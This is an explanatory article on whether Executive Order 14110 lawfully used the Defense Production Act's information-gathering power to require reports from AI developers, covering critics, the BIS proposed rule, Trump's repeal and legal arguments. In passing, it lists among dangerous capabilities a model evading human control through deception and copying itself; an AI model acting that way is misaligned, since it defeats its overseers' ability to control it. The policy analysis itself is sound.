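# The charge that Biden's AI order misused the Defense Production Act

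## The charge, the critics and the 1950 law

Critics charged that President Joe Biden abused the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for mobilizing industry, by using it to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government. The requirement was in Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It applied to companies building a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training work and share the results of their red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to find flaws and dangerous abilities in a model.

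The charge has three premises: that the Act does not cover reports about AI, that it is a law for emergencies and there was no emergency, and that no president had used it like this before. A critic can be right about one and wrong about the others. Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian group that the Koch brothers founded, made all three claims in a late 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*. They wrote that presidents had historically used the Act to prioritize government orders or to help manufacturers pay for new capacity. They said Biden was probably relying on a "rarely used but very coercive provision" to regulate a whole industry, with no crisis to justify it and no input from Congress.

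### What the Act does

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). North Korea had invaded South Korea that summer, and President Harry Truman needed American factories to supply the war. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, traces the Act to the statutes used to mobilize industry in the Second World War and says its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Congress has since expanded it to cover critical infrastructure, public health and critical technologies. Two and a half years before Biden's order, Baker concluded that the Act "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI."

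The original law had seven titles. Congress has repealed four of them, and the three survivors do quite different things.

Title I, the best-known part of the Act, lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other customers, compel a capable company to accept that order, and allocate materials, services and facilities. By Baker's figure, the Defense Department alone uses it more than 300,000 times a year, so most of its use is routine purchasing. The president may use the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs.

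Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to pay for production capacity that companies would not build on their own. The president must first determine, among other things, that industry "cannot or will not provide needed capacity in a reasonable time".

Title VII contains definitions and various general powers, including the legal basis for screening foreign investment. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president require reports and records from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Officials have normally used it to survey an industry and learn who makes what. When President George H.W. Bush, a Republican, signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that in peacetime section 705 "would intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

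Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, because the law has had a sunset clause from the start. Baker counted 53 renewals by 2021. The Congressional Research Service lists four permanent sections. Section 705 is not one of them, so the power to demand reports lapses with the rest. When Biden signed his order, the next expiry date was 30 September 2025, close enough for opponents to treat the renewal as a chance to narrow the law or end it. Congress has lately renewed the Act for short periods. One extension, in December 2025, moved the expiry date from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Act now expires in December 2026, according to Phillips's Fox News report, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026).

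### Who made the charge, and when

Americans for Prosperity's foundation was an early critic. On 14 November 2023, two weeks after the order, it filed Freedom of Information Act requests for records from the Commerce Department and the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) declared that AI "is a reality, not an emergency" and called this use of the Defense Production Act "unprecedented". It was more careful about the legal details, saying only that the order "appears to claim novel authority" over developers who might have no contract with the government.

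In its request to Commerce, the foundation asked for records showing the statutory authority behind Section 4.2. Its search terms included "4555", the number of section 705 in the U.S. Code, so it evidently expected section 705 to be that authority.

Neither agency produced records, and the foundation sued both. In a press release dated 26 January 2024, the foundation said it had filed "today", but the court stamped the complaint on 10 January. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the federal district court in Washington to make the agencies process its requests and hand over documents. It did not ask the court to decide whether the order was lawful.

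Criticism in Congress began mildly. After a Senate forum on AI and national security in early December 2023, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told reporters that his party had concerns about the use of the Act. Axios quoted him as granting that Biden had meant well, "but we'd like to do this with legislation." At a hearing with administration officials on 13 December, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the order's scope was so broad that it "moves us into a permission based approval process." She also found Biden inconsistent for using the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. That second complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of abuse, because someone who wants the president to use the Act to get around slow permitting is not asking for a narrow reading of it.

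Critics had grown harsher by late January 2024, days before the order's first deadlines. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* collected their objections. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Rounds now said, and regulating AI was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for". Carl Szabo, general counsel of the technology trade association NetChoice, called the order "a clear violation of executive authority" and predicted "a swift rebuke from the courts". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the Act is "about production — it has it in the title — and not restriction". Kimbrell wanted Congress to let the Act lapse unless renewal came with "significant reform".

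Twenty Republican state attorneys general made the legal argument formally in February 2024. Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like* (2024) reported that Sean Reyes of Utah led their letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which responded to her department's request for public comment on AI guidelines. According to the Utah Attorney General, the states argued that the Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense but gives him no authority to supervise the development of a new technology. That description roughly fits Title I but leaves out section 705, the provision the states most needed to address. The states also worried that federal control over AI could become a tool for censoring answers as "disinformation".

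Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, devoted a House hearing to the charge on 21 March 2024. The transcript, House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), contains the bluntest version of the charge from any member of Congress. Mace said that using the Act "appears to be executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal." She argued that the Act was for war or national emergency, and that if AI was an emergency it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Thierer, a witness, said that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head", and he quoted the attorneys general, who had said the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Biden had acted while Congress was still debating the matter.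 Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, focused on Section 4.2 and said the president had no authority to impose it on private companies.

The order's opponents had another formal chance to object in 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that surveys defense-related industry, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. On 7 October the Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed a comment asking the agency to withdraw the rule. The group's summary, on Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act* page, again uses the word "abuses". Free-market groups also object to how other presidents have used the law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for Cato, complains that administrations of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

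### What Ted Cruz said and did

In January 2024, staff for Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Politico that his office was exploring changes to the Act as a way to hobble the order. John Thune, then the Senate Republican whip, told reporters that he was working with Cruz and other Republicans to stop the Act from serving as a basis for new AI testing and training rules. These accounts are good evidence that Cruz's office meant to target the Act. But in his own major statements on the order over the following months, Cruz attacked it in general terms and did not mention the Act.

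His opening statement at a hearing on 11 July 2024, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, is typical. He said the administration's executive actions on AI call for "a new regulatory order that protects incumbent operators". He compared this with European regulation and warned that it would make the United States lose its lead over China. At a committee markup later that month, he called the same process "regulatory capture", meaning that large AI companies were helping to write rules that would keep out their competitors.

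Cruz came closest to the subject on 13 September 2024, in a letter to the president of RAND, a research organization that had helped the White House draft the order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he singled out section 4 and its reporting duties. He wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". This overstates the order's reach, since the duties applied to dual-use foundation models, a term Cruz uses in the next sentence. He objected on speech grounds, seeing AI regulation as "a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech". He never argued in the letter that the Defense Production Act failed to authorize the reports.

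Late in 2024, Cruz wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy. In the passages that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he complained that the administration was coordinating with Britain and the European Union without direction from Congress, which is a different question of authority from whether the order misused the Defense Production Act. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in the spring of 2025 Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, was still criticizing the order because it inspired state rules that would burden startups with compliance costs. He objected to regulating AI this way under any statute.

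### The legal charge and the policy complaint

The first press release from Americans for Prosperity contains two different objections in consecutive paragraphs, one about presidential power and one about economic effects. Kimbrell, speaking for the foundation, protested against "unlawful executive action" and said that regulating AI was a job for Congress. Czerniawski then warned that the administration "risks stifling innovation, slowing economic growth" and helping China catch up. If Congress had passed Section 4.2 word for word as a statute, only Czerniawski's objection would still have applied.

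Most of the critics mixed legal objections with policy ones, though Szabo's remark to Politico about executive authority was purely legal and McMorris Rodgers was mainly worried about a permission system. In one speech, Mace called the order illegal and said that it could scare off would-be developers and that the government might fail to protect the data it collected. On this last point she borrowed a phrase from John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who had warned that the reports would amount to a "target list" for foreign hackers. That is a serious worry about Section 4.2, whether or not the section is lawful.

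The order's defenders at the hearing argued in a similar way. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings said that the president had turned to the Act because Congress had not acted. Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the panel's senior Democrat, told his colleagues that "this is not a serious Congress" (The Washington Times, 2024) and that a president in that case has an obligation to deal with something so urgent. Congress's inaction may explain why Biden used a law from 1950, but it does not show that the law covers what he did, because a president does not gain statutory powers when Congress is idle.

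### The administration's first reply

The Commerce Department answered first, at the December 2023 hearing. According to Axios, Saif Khan, a department adviser on emerging technologies, told McMorris Rodgers that the department did not regard the reporting requirement as an approval process. "It's really just an information gathering exercise," he said. A department spokesperson repeated the phrase to Politico the next month and added that the requirement concerned only "a limited set of advanced models".

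The White House declined to tell Politico why it had chosen the Act. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, had defended the choice at an Aspen Institute event, saying that Biden used the power "because there is — no kidding — a national security concern". Democrats in Congress mostly backed Biden, though a Democratic Senate Commerce staffer thought nobody should use the Act "in a heavy-handed fashion". By 29 January 2024 the companies were about to start reporting their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

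Buchanan answers the claim that there was no emergency by pointing to a national security concern instead. That is a looser standard, because such a concern can last for decades, which was Mace's complaint. The Commerce Department's answer matters more legally, although its officials offered it as reassurance. If the order only gathered information, Thierer's point about production and restriction doesn't address the relevant part of the Act, and the question is how much information section 705 lets a president demand, and from whom.

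## What the order required of AI developers

In Section 4.2 of the order, Biden gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo 90 days to demand reports from developers of the largest AI models and owners of large computing clusters. No company owed the government a report until her department asked for one. Biden's stated aim in invoking the Defense Production Act was to keep "safe, reliable, and effective AI" available (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

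### What companies had to report

The developers' duties applied to any company that was building a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. Such a company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work against sophisticated physical and digital threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), and how the company protected them;
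- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests had exposed.

The duty to report computing clusters applied more broadly, to any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed one, whether or not they were training a model. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

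Some of the biggest developers had already promised a degree of openness. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), the order codified voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made to the White House that July.

### Which models and clusters counted

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), and was useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;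 and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

A company can't easily apply that definition to a model it hasn't trained yet. Biden therefore told Raimondo to set technical conditions, and he supplied interim ones based on computing power. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if it sat in a single data center, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

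Morrison Foerster's client alert *The AI Executive Order* (2023) notes that the interim thresholds do not refer to the definition. The law firm thought the likely explanation was that any model over a threshold would automatically meet the definition. This is plausible for general-purpose models but less so for biological ones, because it is not obvious that a model trained mainly on DNA has been trained on "broad data".

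The firm also translated the cluster threshold into hardware. It took the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. A covered cluster would then need

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips.

Running at full theoretical speed, that cluster would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training is slower because chips sit idle while data moves between them. If the cluster averaged 40 percent of its theoretical speed, the run would take about 29 days. The 1,979 figure also assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation and that large training runs generally do not use. Without sparsity, the chip's top speed is about half as high, and the run would take about 58 days. These slowdowns did not affect who had to report, because the cluster threshold depended on theoretical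 speed and the model threshold on the total number of operations. A company with a smaller cluster could still cross 10^26 by training for longer.

No model known in 2023 appears to have exceeded the threshold. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold by Morrison Foerster's calculation. According to a Time report the firm cites, an administration official said at a briefing that the threshold would exclude current models but probably cover the next generation. Companies planning those models could still have to file reports, because the requirements also applied to models they intended to develop.

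The White House exaggerated the order's reach before Cruz did. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would "apply to all future commercial AI models in the US", but it applied only to models above the thresholds.

### Reporting, testing and approval

Section 4.2 did not create a license, require approval before release or ban anything. It gave Commerce no power to stop a training run, delay a launch or order a company to fix a model. A company that had reported alarming test results could have released the model the next day without breaching the section. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes a similar distinction in discussing the Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic, saying that Biden used the power to collect information in Title VII, while the threat probably rested on Title I's power to compel.

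Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, made Section 4.2 sound stronger than it was. He told Boak in January 2024 that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar," but the section set no safety standard for release. Remarks like his make McMorris Rodgers's fear of a "permission based approval process" easier to understand, though the order's text does not support it.

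It is less clear whether the section forced companies to run tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, described it as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". In the fact sheet accompanying the order, reproduced in *Biden AI Exec Order* (2023), the White House wrote only that developers must "share their safety test results".

The order's wording on test results differs for the periods before and after NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance on red-team testing. Before the guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had "conducted" on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. This plainly required them to report existing results. After the guidance, they had to report a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing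 based on guidance developed by NIST". Mercatus's reading has some basis here, because the phrase seems to imply that every covered model would go through such a test.

Still, Biden never ordered companies to test their models. In Section 4.1, he told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to do so, which suggests help more than compulsion. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, likewise describes Commerce's later proposed rule as covering the results of any safety exercises "conducted". Section 4.2 is better read as requiring only reports. It would still have put some pressure on companies to test, since a developer that had done no testing would have had to admit that to a federal agency.

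### The rest of the order

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, as Morrison Foerster notes, and that part did not depend on the Defense Production Act. For example, Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating models and the Treasury to report on how banks should manage AI risks. Some instructions pointed toward binding regulation, such as one directing officials to take steps to make safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". That passage was closer to a plan to regulate AI than Section 4.2 was, but it did not invoke the Act.

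Even within Section 4.2, only the first two subsections, (a) and (b), concerned reports under the Act. In the others, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. For those rules he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. He notified Congress of this the same day, in a letter published as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023). He cited no declared emergency for the developers' reports.

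### The first reports

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. Raimondo said at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to use the Act to make companies disclose their largest training projects and safety testing, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

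Three days later the administration announced that it had used the Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Boak reported that companies did not yet have a common testing standard because NIST was still developing one. The public cannot judge how much the government learned, since the Act makes survey answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense.

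The Bureau of Industry and Security later called this a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). A single survey could not satisfy an order for reports "on an ongoing basis", and in September 2024 the agency proposed a permanent system.

### The proposed rule

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. The proposal kept the main model threshold and changed several other conditions.

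| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster connections | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data center | No such condition |
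| Timing of reports | Ongoing | Every quarter |

The words "without sparsity" roughly double the number of H100 chips needed to reach the threshold in the earlier example, to about 101,000, so fewer clusters would be covered. Dropping the single-site condition could have extended coverage to clusters spread across several buildings.

Each quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it planned a covered training run or cluster within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that had reported before but had nothing new to report would have to tell BIS so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

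BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is modest for companies of this size but much more than the "e-mail or two" every few months that Bullock describes.

BIS cited its authority under section 705, which earlier presidential orders had delegated to the Commerce Department. It argued that safety tests were relevant to defense production because makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which models would be available, how well their developers guarded them and how reliably they worked, since an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people.

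The proposal went beyond the order in one way that supports the critics. BIS wrote that Section 4.2 "mandates" reports in four categories, but Biden's text contains only the first three. The fourth covers other information about a model's safety and reliability or about national security risks. The agency's questions also "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Bullock, who supported the rule, said this would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities", backed by possible civil and criminal penalties. BIS would still only have been able to ask questions, but with no clear limit on what it could ask.

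### The comments

The leading AI developers, which would have to file the reports, did not oppose mandatory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to respond, some clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The lack of opposition made a lawsuit less likely, since in Bullock's view probably only a company subject to the rule could bring one. It has little bearing on whether the rule was lawful, because a company may accept an unlawful demand for commercial or political reasons.

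Opposition came from groups other than the leading AI developers. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation repeated its objection that the Act is a law for emergencies and defense production. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing power to decide who must report. That objection concerns the rule's design and would apply equally to a rule that Congress had expressly authorized.

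### The repeal

Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation came in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which listed Biden's order among 78 Biden-era actions and gave no specific reason for including it. In the opening passage, Trump accused the previous administration of "illegal" practices, but only in general terms.

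Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Trump justified this order on economic grounds, calling existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation". Neither order mentioned the Defense Production Act, so Trump ended the reporting program without endorsing the claim that Biden had misused the law. He also left in place the 2012 order that delegates the section 705 survey power to Commerce.

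BIS never finalized its rule, and it does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. *Docket No. 240905-0231* (2024), a page on the Federal Register index FR Tracker, lists only the original proposal. The quarterly reports never began, and the January 2024 survey is the only collection of information from AI developers that BIS has described carrying out under Section 4.2.

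## Whether the Act's power to demand information covers AI developers

In Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden cited the Defense Production Act as a whole without naming the part he was relying on. This made the order easier to challenge, because a president can bind private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or Congress has given him that power, as Morrison Foerster pointed out a week after the signing.

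Supporters and critics nonetheless agreed that the likely source was section 705. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) noted that Biden's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording. They added that Raimondo had called the exercise "a survey", and officials normally use section 705 to conduct surveys. In his written testimony for Mace's hearing, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) also thought section 705 was probably "the most relevant" provision. BIS confirmed this when it proposed its rule that September.

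### The text of section 705

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows the president to demand information and reports from "any person" when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. He may also inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The power is not limited to companies with government contracts. Chilson and Americans for Prosperity both pointed out that some AI developers had none, but this makes no legal difference.

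In 2003 Congress added a sentence about industry studies, which states that the president's authority "includes" gathering information to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. If this sentence is a separate ground for demanding information, the government need not show that a study will help it use any other power in the Act. The government may have to show this if the sentence only gives an example of administering the Act.

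The president must issue regulations to ensure that officials define an inquiry's scope and purpose before it begins, and that no government agency already has adequate data. By July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, the Commerce Department had published almost nothing about its January survey beyond what was in the order, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met the first condition. The second was probably easier to meet, since most of the information the survey sought existed only inside the companies.

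Anyone who willfully refuses to comply with a demand for information under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but prison and contempt are serious penalties.

Section 705 also protects survey answers that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. The rule protects companies against careless or malicious officials, but it does little about Villasenor's worry that foreign hackers would steal the reports.

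Section 705 also gives the president this power for two years after the Act expires, even though the section is one of the provisions that expire.

### The critics' argument

Chilson's testimony and Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief that Ashley Mehra wrote for the Mercatus Center while a law student at Yale, contain the most developed versions of the case against using section 705. Leaving aside the claim that there was no emergency, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

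1. Congress wrote the Act to make sure that industry produces what national defense needs.
2. Section 705 lets the president collect information only to serve that purpose.
3. Biden wanted the AI reports for something else, the general regulation of AI.
4. Section 705 therefore did not authorize them.

Chilson supported the first premise by citing the powers in Titles I and III and the Act's declared focus on "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services". Thierer made the same point more briefly when he said the Act is about production "and not restriction". Mehra drew a similar conclusion from the Act's structure and repeated wording.

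On the second point, Mehra argued that the president's discretion extends only to enforcing or administering the Act "as written". Chilson supported the point with an argument from practice, saying that officials mostly use section 705 surveys to learn where they should spend Title III money on new capacity.

Both critics thought the AI reports had nothing to do with capacity. Chilson said Biden was using the Act to extend government quality controls to ordinary commercial products. He argued that there was no shortage to fix, since Biden had written that AI was advancing at "rapid speed". Mehra added that the AI market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She thought the reports were better suited to "informing future regulatory frameworks" than to protecting the supply of anything the military needed.

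### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is broadly right, but Thierer overstates it. Title VII includes the power to block foreign takeovers, as Mehra notes in her own summary of the Act, and that is a power to restrict. Morrison Foerster also notes that the 1950 law let the president fix wages and cap prices. The Act is mainly about production, but Congress has never limited the president to encouraging it. In any case, the AI reporting requirement restricted very little.

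Bullock and colleagues go further and argue that safety testing is part of production, as much a step in sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They cite as precedent a 2018 survey of C-17 military aircraft suppliers that devoted more than ten pages to security spending. The comparison works well for tests of a model's reliability, but it is weaker for tests on biological weapons, because those measure what a malicious user could do with a model that works perfectly.

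The critics' second premise is stronger than their first. The words "in his discretion" let the president judge how much information he needs, but the information must still help him administer the Act. Bullock and colleagues concede something similar, that he might have to show the information is relevant to "national defense". Much therefore depends on what that term means.

The Act defines national defense as programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign countries and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Emergency preparedness covers both natural and human-caused disasters. Critical infrastructure covers systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would debilitate national security, including economic security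 and public health. Under this definition, information about a model that could help hackers break into a power grid is relevant to national defense.

Mehra reads the definition more narrowly, as a list of "tangible areas" tied to "immediate and foreseeable threats". The words "tangible" and "immediate" do not appear in the definition, and she infers both limits mainly from how earlier presidents used the Act. A court might give that history some weight. But Mehra also argues that when Congress explicitly defines a term, that definition is its only meaning, which implies that a court should not add conditions Congress left out.

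Morrison Foerster was more cautious than either side. Its lawyers quoted the definition in full and said the question was whether the AI reports fell within it, but they did not answer that question or mention section 705.

The third premise is the most important, and the critics' evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Biden had broad social aims, and in the order's opening sections he wrote about fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and weak competition. Mehra quotes those sections as though they explained why Biden wanted the reports, but they introduce the whole order, most of which did not depend on the Act. In Section 4.2 itself, Biden said the aim was to keep reliable AI available, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". Chilson quoted part of that sentence, stopped before those words and called it a "generic reference" to the Act.

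A president could use the right words to disguise a different purpose, so it matters what officials planned to do with the information. BIS wrote in its Federal Register proposal that it needed to know how many companies were building these models to decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". That is very close to what Chilson described as the normal use of a survey. BIS also argued that the government needed to prepare for hostile groups using the models to make weapons.

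BIS published this reasoning more than seven months after it sent out its survey, so a skeptical judge might have treated it as an afterthought. Critics could also have quoted Ben Buchanan's remark that companies "need to meet that bar" before releasing a model, which sounds like regulation. But the government's case does not require a shortage of AI, because officials may study an industry to find out whether it can support national defense, even if it turns out that it can. Mehra quotes the sentence on industry studies but never discusses it separately.

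Her disagreement with the Biden administration is narrower than the word "unlawful" suggests. She calls section 705 the plausible source of the reporting duty and says its broad language "would grant the president significant discretion" to require reports from AI developers. She also expected courts to defer to President Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a concrete link to national defense, identifiable threats and measures that serve tangible defense needs.

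One of the lawful measures Mehra proposes is requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter enemy cyberattacks. This would demand more of companies than Biden's order did, and section 705 alone could not support it, because the power to obtain information does not include the power to order training.

### Three demands

Section 705 covers some kinds of information more easily than others, though both sides tend to discuss the AI reports as a group. Three examples are a count of large computing clusters, red-team results on biological weapons, and test results on discrimination.

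The count of computing clusters, which Biden expressly requested, fits the Act's power to demand information best. Computing power is industrial capacity in the ordinary sense, like a steel mill's output. Officials can hardly decide whether to subsidize more of it or put defense orders first without knowing how much exists. Even someone who accepts the critics' first two premises should therefore accept this demand.

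Biden also asked for test results on biological weapons, a subject that falls within homeland security and emergency preparedness. It is harder to explain how these results would help the president administer the Act, since they do not measure what industry can produce. BIS answered that they would show whether the government needed to invest in the defense industrial base to counter the danger. If a model made it much easier to create a pathogen, for example, officials might use Title III to pay for more vaccine production. That connection is reasonable but less direct than the one for clusters.

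Test results on discrimination fit the Act's purpose worst, because a hiring model's bias against older applicants seems unlikely to affect anything in the Act's definition of national defense. Biden did not list discrimination among the results that companies had to report, but the order's general definition of red-team testing includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers look for. Later reports were to follow NIST's testing guidance, so companies might have had to report results on discrimination if that guidance covered bias. BIS copied the order's definition into its proposed rule and left itself free to ask about other topics.

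Mehra's complaint about algorithmic bias therefore applies to information the government might have asked for later. If it had, a company would have had a good argument for refusing to answer those questions, but not for withholding the location of its data center.

### The constitutional arguments

Chilson also argued that Biden could not use the Act as a "shortcut around the U.S. Constitution", because lawmaking belongs to Congress, which was then considering 78 AI bills. But Congress had already passed section 705, and pending bills do not repeal an existing law. Whether Biden bypassed Congress therefore depends on whether section 705 covers the reports.

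Mehra cited three court cases to show how judges might decide the question. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. She concluded from it that courts will not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. That is true, but Biden was in a better position than Truman, who had no statute authorizing the seizure.

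*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* is a closer match. President Clinton had issued an order under the Procurement Act, which lets a president do what he "shall deem necessary" to carry out that law. By Mehra's account, the federal appeals court in Washington said that even such broad wording requires a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes. It is not enough for an order to do some good. A judge applying this test to Section 4.2 would have had to look for a link between each kind of report and national defense. BIS's proposal would have helped the government, because the agency gave a defense reason for each main category of information. Questions about discrimination would probably have failed this test.

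The major questions doctrine was potentially a greater threat. It requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges to "hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to confer such authority". Mehra thought a court might apply the doctrine to Biden's order because of the cost of compliance, possible delays to new products and political interest in AI. That interest had led state legislators to introduce 694 bills in 2024. She acknowledged that she had no dollar figures and that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations.

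The reporting duty looks small beside the policies the Court has rejected. Kimbrell and Czerniawski, in The Hill, compared the order with Biden's plan to forgive hundreds of billions of dollars in student loans and his vaccine-or-test mandate for businesses with more than 100 employees. BIS expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which even at $1,000 an hour would have cost the companies a total of $5 million a year. A challenger could have replied that AI is politically important whatever the paperwork costs, and that a president who can demand continuous reports from this industry can demand them from almost any other.

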